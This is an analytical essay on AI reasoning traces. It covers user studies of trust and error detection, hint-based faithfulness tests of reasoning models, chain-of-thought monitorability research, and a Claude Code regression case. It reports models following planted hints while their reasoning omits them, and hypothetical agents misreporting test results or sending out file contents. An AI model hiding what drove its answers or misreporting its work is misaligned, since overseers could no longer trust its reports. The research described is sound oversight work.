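*wrong accepted = right accepted + 100 − (2 × accuracy)*

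With answers only, this gives 60.9 + 100 − (2 × 53.8) = 53.3%. With the raw trace, it gives 76.0 + 100 − (2 × 60.4) = 55.2%. The same calculation gives the other values in the table, apart from small rounding differences.

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discrimination (points) | False trust |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Answer only | 60.9% | 53.3% | 7.6 | 46.7% |
| Raw trace | 76.0% | 55.2% | 20.8 | 42.1% |
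| Summary | 64.6% | 52.1% | 12.5 | 44.6% |
| Argument for the answer | 75.0% | 58.3% | 16.7 | 43.8% |
| Arguments on both sides | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 | 40.9% |

People who read the raw trace accepted right answers 15 percentage points more often than people who saw only the answer, and wrong answers only two points more often. They distinguished right answers from wrong ones as well as people who read arguments on both sides. False trust, the share of accepted answers that were wrong, was lower in every group that saw an explanation than in the answer-only group. This contradicts the claim in the paper's introduction that raw traces and one-sided arguments increased false trust.

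Another table in the paper gives slightly different rates, apparently because it includes one more participant in most groups. In that table, participants accepted wrong answers 54.2% of the time with answers only and 54.0% with the raw trace, so even the direction of this tiny change is uncertain.

The experiment is too small to prove that raw traces help. Discrimination was 13 points higher with raw traces than with answers alone, but a rough 95% interval runs from a loss of 6 points to a gain of 33. Even this interval assumes that the judgments were independent, although each person made eight of them. The main text reports no significance tests. Still, the results give little support to the claim that raw traces persuade people without informing them.

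Arguments on both sides do have an advantage when accepting a wrong answer would do serious harm. Compared with the raw trace, they reduced acceptance of both right and wrong answers by 8.3 points, so readers became more cautious but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

Whether that caution is worthwhile depends on how often the model is right and how much harm each kind of mistake does. Suppose a coding agent gets 80 of 100 tasks right and the same acceptance rates apply. The user would then accept about 6.7 more right results with the raw trace than with the two-sided arguments, but also about 1.7 more wrong ones. The arguments would be the better choice only if accepting a wrong result did more than four times as much harm as rejecting a right one. That could easily be true for a bug in a payment system but probably not for one in a throwaway script.

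Palod and colleagues' strongest evidence against raw traces comes from a question participants answered after judging each answer, which asked whether the text had helped them understand how the model reached it. The published percentages imply the following counts of accepted answers.

| | Found helpful: right | Found helpful: wrong | Not helpful: right | Not helpful: wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
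| Raw trace | 55 of 62 (89%) | 43 of 51 (84%) | 20 of 38 (53%) | 11 of 49 (22%) |
| Summary | 55 of 66 (83%) | 44 of 62 (71%) | 11 of 34 (32%) | 7 of 38 (18%) |
| Arguments on both sides | 53 of 73 (73%) | 30 of 66 (45%) | 12 of 23 (52%) | 15 of 30 (50%) |

When people found a raw trace helpful, they accepted almost every answer, right or wrong. They were much better at telling right answers from wrong ones when the trace had not helped them. When the text gave arguments on both sides, people who found it helpful were better at telling the answers apart than those who did not, and they rejected more than half of the wrong ones. A feeling of understanding therefore seems to be a poor reason to accept an answer after reading a raw trace. But participants rated the text after making their decision, and some may have called a trace helpful because they had already accepted its conclusion.

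Participants found raw traces helpful 57% of the time and one-sided arguments 83% of the time, although a different model wrote the arguments afterwards without access to how R1 reached its answers. Palod and colleagues also cite earlier work by Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati in which users found raw traces the least interpretable.

### The errors readers notice

Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, put errors into the reasoning to see whether people would spot them. They showed 800 people one moral scenario each, consisting of an image, a short text, and a model's verdict with its reasoning. Some of the reasoning was sound, and the rest left out an important step, contradicted itself or included an invented detail.

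| Reasoning | Readers who reported an error | Trust (1 to 7) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sound | 15.5% | 3.23 |
| Step left out | 39.4% | 2.86 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 2.22 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 2.33 |

Missing steps were the hardest errors to notice. Even when the reasoning was sound, 15.5% of readers reported an error. A missing step raised that rate by only 24 percentage points, compared with 54 for a contradiction. Readers can find a contradiction in the text itself, but they can notice a missing step only if they know it should be there.

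This is a particular problem for summaries, which shorten reasoning by leaving things out. In an example from Palod and colleagues, the raw trace works through an integral line by line, but the summary replaces the working with "After performing the necessary calculations, we find". The answer is right, but if the model had made an error in those lines, someone reading only the summary could not have found it. This may be partly why people were better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones with raw traces than with summaries, though in such a small experiment the gap could also be chance.

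People who missed an error trusted the model almost as much as people who had read sound reasoning (3.12 against 3.23), while people who reported one gave an average of 1.99. Park and colleagues do not claim that agreeing with a verdict makes people less attentive. People who disliked the verdict could also have been quicker to find fault with the reasoning.

Readers were less likely to notice a problem when the same argument was worded confidently. They reported errors in 50% of cases when the reasoning used words such as "might" and "perhaps", 47% when the wording was neutral, and 41% when it used phrases such as "without doubt". Confident wording did not change how much they said they trusted the model.

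*Seeing the Reasoning* (Sun, Wei and colleagues, 2026) found that wording similarly affects whether people accept an answer. Its 68 participants each saw six factual questions with answers and short step-by-step reasoning. Half the reasoning contained a planted flaw, and some ended with a sentence about how sure the model was.

| What varied | Answers accepted |
| --- | --- |
| Sound reasoning | 94% |
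| Flawed reasoning | 86% |
| Closing sentence expressing certainty | 96% |
| No closing sentence | 91% |
| Closing sentence expressing doubt | 84% |

The closing sentence made a difference of 12 points, compared with 8 for the flaw. The researchers assigned the closing sentences regardless of whether the reasoning was sound, so readers could not use them to judge it. A coding agent that ends its reasoning with "I'm confident this is the cause" could influence a developer in the same way.

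Readers who noticed a flaw did not necessarily make a better decision. In the example that Sun and colleagues print, the reasoning wrongly places Miami in California, but its conclusion that Miami is not on the West Coast is correct. Someone who rejected the answer because of the mistake would have been wrong. Sun and colleagues also claim in their discussion that flawed reasoning reduced trust compared with showing none, but every participant had access to some reasoning, so the experiment couldn't test this.

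Sun and colleagues also varied when the reasoning appeared: with the answer, after a short delay, or only when the user pressed a button. Acceptance did not differ significantly between these timings, but with 22 or 23 people in each group, the study could have detected only a large difference. The result gives no clear reason to prefer always-visible reasoning over reasoning that users have to open, as in Claude Code.

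The layout of the reasoning may matter more. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) tested six formats on 50 people recruited in university classes, using arithmetic, logic and factual questions. Some of the reasoning contained a single planted error. The table shows four of the formats.

| Format | Overall favourite | False alarms on sound reasoning | Planted errors located |
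| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain steps | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% |
| A plan, then its execution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% |
| A series of smaller problems | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% |
| A general template, then its application | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% |

Plain steps worked best, although slightly more people preferred a plan followed by its execution. As with Magentic-UI's displays, people's preferences were a poor guide to what helped them check. The false-alarm rates of 7.7% and 20.8% rest on very few cases, since they would correspond to errors reported in 2 of 26 and 5 of 24 sound pieces of reasoning. The differences in locating errors are much larger.

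*RETRACE* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025) adds structure to raw reasoning traces. Its program divides a trace into phases, summarises each one, and displays the result as nested blocks or a timeline in which users can open the original text. In a study with 18 people, both displays helped users understand the model's reasoning more accurately and with less perceived effort than the raw text did.

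The two results are compatible because raw traces are much longer than Lim and colleagues' examples, which averaged about four steps. Felder and colleagues cite a small reasoning model that averaged over 15,000 tokens on maths questions. Readers need some help to navigate that much text. But they can understand an argument without judging it well, and presenting a wrong argument more clearly might make it more convincing.

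### Why reasoning text persuades

The researchers offer three explanations for why reasoning text can raise trust without improving judgment. One is fluency, or how easily people read and process something. People tend to mistake that ease for understanding, so a smooth explanation can make them feel they have grasped a problem when they haven't.

Fernandes and colleagues favour this explanation. In their data, people who found the interface more interesting and exciting overestimated their scores more, and once the analysis accounted for this, trust added little to the prediction. But this is a correlation, and excitement is only loosely related to how easily a text reads. The experiments on wording are better evidence because they changed how confident the reasoning sounded without changing the argument.

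Another explanation is that people find the mere presence of a reason persuasive. Fernandes and colleagues cite 2019 work by Eiband and others on placebo explanations, which look like justifications and contain no useful information but could still affect people's trust in a system. A placebo effect would explain why trust rose almost equally with summaries and full traces, which had little in common except that both looked like reasoning.

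The presence of reasoning can't fully explain its effect on trust, because readers also respond to some of the content. Contradictions lowered trust in the moral scenarios, and a flaw in the reasoning made people reject more answers about Miami and similar topics.

The third explanation is the effort that checking takes. Vasconcelos and others argued in 2023 that people weigh whether an explanation is worth the effort of engaging with it. Later researchers draw opposite predictions from this argument. Fernandes and colleagues infer that long, demanding explanations should reduce over-reliance, and they treat their full-trace result as evidence against the argument. Lim and colleagues infer that people check only when checking is easy enough.

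Lim and colleagues' interpretation fits better with the idea that people weigh the effort of checking. If they do, they will often follow a long trace without checking it, which is roughly what many people in the full-trace group described doing. The effort of checking also depends on more than the trace's length, since checking that `exp` is in seconds might take a minute however long the rest of the trace is.

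The explanations can all be partly right, but they suggest different remedies. If fluency is the main problem, vendors should remove confident phrasing from summaries. If checking takes too much effort, they should link each claim to the file or test result that would confirm it. Palod and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Kim and others that gives some support for the second remedy. In that study, explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers, while sources and visible inconsistencies reduced reliance on wrong ones.

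### Why the studies disagree

The clearest conflict is over raw traces. Participants who saw them scored lower in the LSAT experiment but were better at telling right answers from wrong ones in the exam experiment. The LSAT participants had to solve each problem, so a long trace could take the place of their own thinking. The exam participants only had to judge whether an answer was right, and they were paid for each correct judgment. They may have read the trace more critically because they had no other task. The experiments also used different models, and only the LSAT experiment put the answer behind a button.

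If the difference in task is the cause, the effect of reasoning text will depend on when a developer reads it. Reviewing a finished bug fix is much like what the exam participants did. A developer working on a difficult bug alongside an agent is closer to the LSAT participants, and might stop looking for the bug's cause once the agent has suggested one.

The two experiments agree more closely on summaries. In the exam experiment, summaries raised discrimination by 5 points over answers alone, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the LSAT experiment, they did not change scores. Developers who use hosted models mostly see summaries, which have the least evidence of a benefit of any form of reasoning.

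Expertise could also matter. Before seeing each of the model's answers, Palod and colleagues' participants said whether they could solve the problem themselves.

| Accuracy of judgments | Answer only | Raw trace | Summary | Both sides |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "I know the answer immediately" | 80.0% | 63.6% | 79.2% | 61.5% |
| "I might be able to solve it given more time" | 47.4% | 61.7% | 51.8% | 64.0% |
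| "I cannot solve this" | 46.7% | 58.9% | 57.0% | 56.7% |

People who thought they knew the answer did best with no explanation, while everyone else did better with one. The longer texts may have led some people to abandon a correct answer. These results are uncertain because they come from subgroups of already small groups, but they suggest that a developer would gain more from an agent's reasoning in an unfamiliar codebase than in a module they wrote last week.

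Some reasoning is also easier to check than other reasoning. With plain steps, Lim and colleagues' participants located 95.5% of planted errors, mostly in arithmetic and logic. In the moral scenarios, where there was no calculation to repeat, people reported between 39% and 69%. Reasoning about code contains both kinds of claim. A developer can run a test to find out whether a function returns milliseconds, but not to find out whether "clean up the login page" was meant to include deleting the old form.

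Fernandes and colleagues suspect that reasoning text may support accurate trust only when people have a quick way to check the answer, such as a unit test. They suggest testing this directly by giving people the same task with and without such a check. If they are right, the existing experiments probably understate how useful the text is to programmers, because most of them gave people no quick way to check. But the experiments also limited people to short problems with a single answer, and an hour-long coding session produces far more text to read.

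### Getting readers to check

Showing arguments for and against an answer is one way to give readers something to check. In the integral example, the model's answer is right, and the argument against it is that a sign error in one step would lead to option B. This doesn't identify a real mistake, but it shows the reader where a mistake would change the answer.

A coding agent could do the same by ending its report on the login bug with "This fix is wrong if `exp` is already in milliseconds". That sentence is more useful than a general statement of confidence because the developer can check it. But an agent that has misunderstood the task may raise a trivial objection and miss the serious one, and developers will probably stop reading objections that never matter.

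Fernandes and colleagues propose asking people for their own view before they see the model's reasoning. A developer might note where they think the bug is while the agent is still working, then compare that with the agent's explanation. If the agent traces the bug to the expiry check and the developer suspected the session cookie, they have a specific disagreement to settle. Some participants in the LSAT experiment already worked this way without being told to, but the researchers have not tested whether requiring it would help. This step would also take up some of the time the developer hoped to save by using an agent, so it makes more sense for a change to the login code than for a spelling correction.

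## Whether reasoning text reports how the model reached its answer

A developer can check every step of a reasoning trace and still be wrong about how the model reached its answer, because even correct steps may have had little effect on it. Researchers often assume that reasoning text is faithful, meaning that it reports what determined the output. Barez and colleagues estimated in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that almost a quarter of 1,000 recent papers using step-by-step reasoning treated it as a way to interpret the model.

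Nobody can yet identify everything that influences a large model's answer by examining its internal computation. Researchers therefore mostly test faithfulness by changing something in the prompt and looking for signs of the change in the reasoning.

### Planting a hint

Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They wrote sets of similar questions that differed in one biasing feature, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. According to the blog post *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, the feature affected the models' final answers but did not appear in their reasoning.

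*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) applies a recent version of the test to 12 open-weight reasoning models. Suppose a model answers C to a chemistry question. The researcher asks again, adding that a Stanford professor and chemistry expert believes the answer is B, which is wrong. If the model now answers B, the researcher counts the hint as having influenced it. A separate judge model then reads the reasoning and classes it as faithful if it openly relies on the professor's opinion, or unfaithful if it argues for B only from the chemistry, since the model did not choose B without the hint.

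*faithfulness rate = influenced answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint ÷ all influenced answers*

A model may also change its answer for reasons unrelated to the hint. Suppose a model answers 100 questions, switches to the hinted option on 24, and acknowledges the hint in its reasoning for 10 of those. The uncorrected acknowledgment rate is 10 ÷ 24, or 42%. But suppose the model also changes 12 answers when asked the same questions again without hints, and these changes are spread evenly over the three other options. About 4 of the 24 switches would have happened anyway, so the corrected rate is 10 ÷ 20, or 50%. Young's formula omits this correction, so it may make models whose answers vary from run to run look less faithful than they are.

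Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied the test to reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), using six kinds of hint. According to Young, the reasoning text mentioned the hints that influenced the answer 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% of the time for DeepSeek-R1. The unfaithful reasoning was longer than the faithful reasoning, so a trace's length is not evidence that it is complete.

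### Newer models and different judges

The 12 models Young tested did much better. Their reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of the answers it influenced overall, ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. DeepSeek-R1 reached 74.8%, nearly twice the rate Anthropic had reported for it. Larger models were not clearly more faithful than smaller ones.

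The rates depend heavily on what counts as acknowledging a hint. Young scored the same answers in two ways. In one, Claude Sonnet 4 decided whether the reasoning depended on the hint. In the other, a program counted any reasoning with a telltale phrase, such as "professor said", as acknowledging the hint and sent the rest to a panel of three models.

| Hint | Claude Sonnet 4 as judge | Phrase search, then panel |
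| --- | --- | --- |
| The model gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A professor believes this is the answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Tags in the prompt contain an answer key | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone obtained the answer without authorisation | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The problem is clearest with the professor's opinion. Nearly all the reasoning passed the phrase search or the panel, but Claude Sonnet 4 classified only about half of it as depending on the professor. A mention is enough for a user who only wants a warning that the professor might have mattered, but a researcher who wants to know what produced the answer needs the stricter standard, which is harder to apply consistently.

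A later replication ran into the same difficulty. The post *Hint-based CoT faithfulness evals still mostly work* describes the replication, which used an automated research system developed at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research and covered thirty models, including Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and the GPT-5.6 models. The post reports that its author could not reproduce Anthropic's 39% for DeepSeek-R1. R1's reasoning looked far more faithful when Claude Opus 4.8 was the judge, though the result came close to Anthropic's when the older Claude 3 Opus judged it.

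In one disputed case, R1 works through a rule of contract law, arrives at option B, and then notes that the question's metadata also gives B, "so that confirms". Claude 3 Opus decided that the reasoning relied on this hint, while Claude Opus 4.8 decided that R1 would have reached B without it. Either judge could be right, because the text alone doesn't show what R1 would have answered without the hint. Faithfulness rates from different studies are therefore not comparable, although they all find some influences that the reasoning leaves out.

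Anthropic had described the test as no longer useful for its newer models because they rarely followed the hints. The replication found that every Claude model still followed some of them, though the newer ones did so less often. It also compared correct hints with incorrect ones. Although the figures for correct hints come from few questions, all thirty models were less likely to acknowledge a hint when it was correct, with a median gap of 34 percentage points. The gap fell to 19 points after the author removed questions that a model sometimes answered correctly without a hint.

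This matters to developers because they often put a guess in the prompt. Suppose a developer writes "I think the expiry check is wrong", and the agent's reasoning then describes examining the code and finding a fault in that check. The agent may have started from the developer's guess, so its agreement may not be a real second opinion. Results from multiple-choice questions don't establish how often this happens in coding, but a developer who wants an independent diagnosis should still leave the guess out.

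The GPT-5.6 models followed incorrect hints comparatively often and rarely mentioned them. OpenAI releases only summaries of their reasoning, so the hints may have appeared in the raw text and been left out of the summary. That difference matters to researchers, but developers can read only the summary, so they can't see the hints' influence in either case.

Final answers mention the hint even less often than reasoning traces do. In a rough keyword search, Young found references to the hint in about 87.5% of reasoning traces but only 28.6% of final answers. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the figures were 93% and zero. Young takes this as evidence that models suppress the acknowledgement. A simpler explanation is that answers to multiple-choice questions are short and leave out most of the reasoning. In either case, a user who sees only the final answer misses most of the acknowledgements.

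Few prompts contain hints as obvious as an answer key, but researchers have also found unfaithful reasoning without planting any. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) used ordinary test questions in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*. Among other signs, they looked for models that gave the same yes-or-no answer to two contradictory questions and supported it with a different argument each time. Models trained to reason were generally more faithful than other models, but not entirely faithful.

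### Informative without being complete

A reasoning trace can be useful even if it leaves something out. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful even if it never mentions a hint that influenced the answer. No readable text could list everything that affected an answer, so a test for one particular influence provides little evidence about the steps the model did write down.

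Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, argue that complete faithfulness is the wrong goal. They give the example of a model that doesn't write "2 × 2 = 4" during a long multiplication. Its written reasoning is incomplete, but anyone who knows that 2 × 2 is 4 can follow it. Similarly, an agent that fixes the login bug doesn't need to write that a second contains 1,000 milliseconds.

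Guan and colleagues at OpenAI therefore measure monitorability, which is how well an observer, either a person or another model, can predict something about a model's behaviour from its reasoning. The text has to contain the relevant information, and the observer has to understand it. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) similarly divides monitorability into coverage and legibility.

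### Why it matters whether the model needs the reasoning

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between a model that tends to write out its reasoning and one that can't do the task without writing it out. The tendency could disappear with a change in training, but the need is more dependable because it comes from how Transformers work, and nearly all leading models are Transformers.

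A Transformer produces text one token at a time. For each token, it passes information through a fixed number of layers, from first to last. A result from a late layer can get back to an early layer only if the model writes it as a token and then reads that token. A calculation with more consecutive steps than the layers can perform must therefore pass through the text, which makes the text a form of working memory.

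A model can probably recognise a missing factor of 1,000 without writing anything. Following an expiry time through eight functions, each of which may change it, takes more consecutive steps, so the model is more likely to leave intermediate results in the trace. Korbak and colleagues caution that people can usually read these traces because models learn from human language, but that this is not guaranteed to last. They also caution that the text may omit relevant reasoning even when some of the reasoning has to appear there.

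A model can follow a hint without any calculation. If the hint says a professor recommends B, the model can choose B and then write an argument for it. Low scores on hint tests may therefore reveal little about harder tasks. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, tested this with questions that models could not feasibly answer without a clue. According to METR's *June–August 2025 progress report* (2025), when a model needed reasoning to use the clue, the reasoning text almost always contained enough information for an automated monitor to detect that use.

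OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes 13 evaluations covering 24 environments. In some, researchers changed the prompt and asked a monitoring model why the behaviour had changed. In others, the monitor had to identify which steps the model had taken to solve a problem, or whether its output had a certain property, such as cheating on a coding task. In almost every setting, a monitor that read the reasoning did substantially better than one that saw only the actions and final output. Models that reasoned for longer were generally easier to monitor. However, results were very poor on one test of whether the reasoning revealed an attempt to please the user.

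These results suggest that reasoning text can give clues about motives, which actions alone seldom reveal. But a developer may not do as well as OpenAI's monitors, which were models that read the raw reasoning text of OpenAI's own systems. Customers get a summary at most and may not read it.

*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) found with small open-weight models that reasoning text may not report how a model reached its answer, even when the model needs that text to reach it. In one task, a model had to choose among ten thyroid conditions from a patient's details and laboratory results. To find out whether a detail mattered, the researchers compared how often the model reached the right diagnosis with and without that detail in the prompt.

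*minimum share influenced = (rate right with the detail − rate right without it) ÷ rate right with the detail*

If a model is right 50% of the time with the detail and 40% without it, the detail must have influenced at least 20% (10 ÷ 50) of the correct diagnoses. If the model's reasoning text is faithful, the detail should appear as a reason in at least 20% of them.

For Qwen3-8B, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of correct diagnoses on average. A field labelled "query on thyroxine" (a thyroid medicine) influenced at least 24%. The model almost never gave either as a reason in its reasoning text. In these cases it had less than a 1% chance of reaching the correct diagnosis without reasoning, so it can't have chosen the answer first and justified it afterwards.

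Bürger and colleagues explain that a model may need written reasoning to do a task, but not for a particular detail to influence its answer. For example, it might use the text to convert laboratory values but take the patient's age into account without writing anything about it. To test this, they added the detail only after the model had settled on an answer. This produced about 7% of the full effect for sex and 14% for the thyroxine field. Most of the influence therefore came through the written reasoning, which the detail changed without being given as a reason.

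They expect an influence to become visible when the model has to spend several consecutive steps specifically on it. This is a hypothesis, and their largest model had only 31 billion parameters. If it is right, a coding agent's trace should reveal a long calculation more reliably than a slight bias. For example, a misleading function name might bias the agent towards the wrong diagnosis without appearing in the trace as a reason.

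According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, that model is less monitorable than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Whether readers can tell which step influenced which

Even if the trace contains the steps that mattered, a reader still has to identify them. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, tested whether readers can do this, using reasoning that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B wrote for simple maths problems. They deleted one earlier sentence at a time and had the model write the next sentence again. If the new sentence had a clearly different meaning, they counted the deleted sentence as an influence on the original.

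The researchers then gave 80 people 50 multiple-choice questions based on these results. Each question showed the reasoning up to a target sentence and asked which of four earlier sentences had influenced it. It also showed how the target sentence would begin if the influential sentence were missing. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time. The participants averaged 29% correct, and nobody reached 50%. Education, experience with AI and time spent on a question made no clear difference to accuracy.

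| | Correct answers |
| --- | --- |
| Guessing | 25% |
| All questions | 29.0% |
| Questions about DeepSeek-R1's reasoning | 37.8% |
| Questions about Qwen3-32B's reasoning | 20.9% |

People who read Qwen3-32B's reasoning did worse than if they had guessed, which suggests that the text led them to choose the wrong sentence. On half of the questions, at least 50% of participants chose the same sentence, but that sentence was correct on only 40% of those questions.

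In one question, a model is solving a problem about James, who runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the task is to choose the earlier sentence in its reasoning that most influenced the target sentence, "Each sprint is 60 meters." The correct choice is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," because without it the model no longer begins by listing the facts. A reader would naturally choose the earlier sentence that gives the length of a sprint.

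This result is narrower than the paper's title suggests. The model could still read the length of a sprint in the original problem, so deleting the sentence that repeats it made little difference. A reader who chose that sentence was wrong that it caused the next sentence, but right that it supports it. The test also covered only effects on the next sentence, not on the final answer, and the models solved all the problems correctly. People can evidently follow a model's argument and still misjudge how the model uses its text.

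A developer checking whether `exp` is in seconds only needs to follow the argument in the reasoning text. But if the agent has deleted the wrong directory, the developer can't reliably tell which instruction it misread by picking out the sentence that looks responsible.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI ask of their models

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish documents that describe how their models should behave. Under Anthropic's January 2026 constitution, Claude may explore ideas freely before it answers, but its reasoning should lead into the final response and reflect the real reasons for what it does. Claude should also be honest about what it did and did not do, how confident it is, and any mistakes it made. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, models should not mislead users, either by making false statements or by leaving out important information. This includes misleading them about whether the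 model followed their instructions.

An agent that writes "all tests pass now" after running 12 of 44 tests would not meet the standard in either document. The documents are not evidence that a model meets that standard. Rewarding reasoning for looking honest could also make it less informative. OpenAI had this risk in mind when it hid o1's reasoning, and Guan and colleagues write that it still aims to avoid putting strong optimisation pressure directly on the reasoning. Korbak and colleagues write that displaying raw reasoning carries the same risk but would let users report problems. They don't recommend for or against displaying it.

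OpenAI concluded from its own experiments that its models were not forthcoming in their answers to users. Researchers asked models follow-up questions, such as whether they had used the hint in a meaningful way. The reasoning behind the replies gave monitors more information than the replies alone. A developer who asks an agent why it opened a file usually gets only the less informative reply. Asking takes little effort and may produce a useful lead, but the answer also needs checking.

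### What a developer can infer

The action log can show that an agent opened `.env`, but not why. A raw reasoning trace provides some evidence about the reason. If the trace contains "the user suspects the expiry check, so start there", the developer has good grounds to think that the user's suggestion mattered. A trace that doesn't mention the suggestion is much weaker evidence that it didn't matter, and how weak depends on how often the model acknowledges such influences.

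Suppose a developer thinks there is a 30% chance that a suggestion swayed the agent, and suppose the trace never includes an influence that wasn't there. If real influences appear in the trace 25% of the time, as they did for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in Anthropic's test, a trace that omits the suggestion lowers the chance only to 24%. If they appear 75% of the time, as they did for DeepSeek-R1 in Young's test, the chance falls to 10%. Nobody has measured these rates for coding agents at work, so a developer can't know which case applies.

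A reasoning summary supports weaker conclusions than the raw trace. An acknowledgement in the summary is still useful evidence, because the summarising model probably took it from the trace. A missing acknowledgement is even weaker evidence than it would be in the raw trace, since either the reasoning model or the summarising model may have left it out.

Comparing the log with the reasoning can expose a contradiction. In the login example, the agent wrote that it would check `.env` for a custom token lifetime. If its next actions use that lifetime or go back to `auth.ts`, the stated reason is plausible. If it instead sends the file's contents to a server, the developer should rely on the log rather than the stated reason.

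A developer can use the researchers' method to test whether something in the prompt influenced the agent. For example, they can restore the original code, remove their guess about the expiry check from the prompt, and run the task again. One different result is weak evidence, because an agent may vary between identical runs. But if the agent blames the expiry check in all five runs with the guess, and the session cookie in all five runs without it, the guess almost certainly made the difference, regardless of the reasons given in the traces.

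## What logs are worth when something has gone wrong

A developer can repeat one bug fix five times to test what influenced an agent. Testing whether the agent has become worse over several months is harder, because users can't go back to the old service. In the spring of 2026, some Claude Code users tried to test this with the sessions saved on their disks.

### Fewer reads before each edit

Stella Laurenzo, senior director of AI at the chip maker AMD, made the best-known attempt. PC Gamer's *AMD's senior director of AI thinks 'Claude has regressed'* identified her as the author of a long complaint on GitHub. According to TechRadar, she argued that Claude Code "cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks". The developer Ben Vanik published an analysis with the same totals, *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (2026), which covers 6,852 session files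 and 234,760 tool calls between 30 January and 1 April.

| | 30 Jan to 12 Feb | 13 Feb to 7 Mar | 8 to 23 Mar |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| File reads per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Edits to files the agent had not recently read | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |
| User interruptions per 1,000 tool calls | 0.9 | 1.9 | 5.9 |

An agent that edits a file without reading it may repeat code that already exists or put new code in the wrong place. Vanik describes a pattern in which the agent inserted code between a function and the comment explaining it.

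The first two rows come from the harness's record, not from the model's account of its work. The rise in interruptions suggests that the user had noticed a problem without needing any analysis, but the counts gave Anthropic more specific information than a complaint that Claude had become lazy.

Another count in the analysis is much weaker evidence. Vanik had written a script that stopped the agent from finishing when its message contained phrases such as "known limitation" or "should I continue". The script fired 173 times from 8 March onwards and never before, and TechRadar repeated the rise from zero. But Vanik's account implies that he wrote the script because the problem had already appeared. If the script wasn't running in February, the earlier zero isn't evidence of how the agent behaved then.

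### Estimating the length of hidden reasoning

By mid-March, Vanik's session files no longer contained any reasoning text because Anthropic had decided to hide it. Each block of reasoning still came with an encrypted signature. The analysis found 7,146 blocks with both text and a signature, and the correlation between their lengths was 0.971, so signature length accounted for about 94% of the variation in text length.

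That relationship makes it possible to estimate the length of text nobody can read. The published figures imply a simple conversion:

*estimated characters of reasoning = characters in the signature × 0.38*

A signature of 1,560 characters, for example, gives an estimate of about 590.

| Period | Estimated median length of a reasoning block |
| --- | --- |
| 30 January to 8 February | 2,200 characters |
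| Late February | 720 characters |
| 1 to 5 March | 560 characters |
| From 12 March, with all text hidden | 600 characters |

Only the last row needs the estimate. The text was fully visible until 4 March, so anyone with the files could measure the large fall in February directly. The last row also shows no further fall when the text disappeared. This contradicts the analysis's main claim, that hiding the reasoning "correlates precisely" with the decline in quality. It supports Cherny's statement that Anthropic had changed only the display.

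The estimate has two weaknesses. Claude Opus 4.6 returns summaries of its reasoning, so the 7,146 pairs probably measure the length of the summaries, not of the reasoning. The median block length can also fall if the model starts writing many short blocks while reasoning as much per task as before.

Cherny replied on 6 April that Claude, which had carried out the analysis, might have mistaken missing text for missing reasoning. This objection holds against counting hidden blocks as empty, but not against an estimate based on signatures. He also named two changes that would have affected the length of reasoning. From 9 February, the new Opus 4.6 set its own reasoning length, which Anthropic calls adaptive thinking. In early March, Anthropic lowered the default effort setting, which controls how much work the model puts into a response.

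### Comparing the dates

On 23 April, Anthropic published a postmortem, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which traced users' complaints to three changes:

- From 4 March to 7 April, the default effort was medium instead of high. Anthropic wanted to shorten waits that made the program look frozen.
- From 26 March to 10 April, a bug discarded the model's earlier reasoning. Claude Code should have cleared old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Instead it cleared it on every later turn, so the model kept working with less and less memory of why it had chosen its approach.
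- From 16 to 20 April, an instruction told the model to write at most 25 words between tool calls and, for most tasks, at most 100 in its final response. One evaluation later showed a 3% drop in performance.

InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* concluded that the symptoms in Laurenzo's analysis closely match these three causes, although the postmortem doesn't verify all her claims. The dates match much less closely.

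| Week beginning | Reads per edit | What changed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 February | 6.3 | |
| 9 February | 5.2 | Adaptive thinking (9 February) |
| 16 February | 2.8 | |
| 23 February | 3.2 | |
| 2 March | 2.5 | Lower default effort (4 March) |
| 9 March | 2.2 | |
| 16 March | 1.7 | |
| 23 March | 2.0 | Bug that discarded reasoning (26 March) |
| 30 March | 1.6 | |

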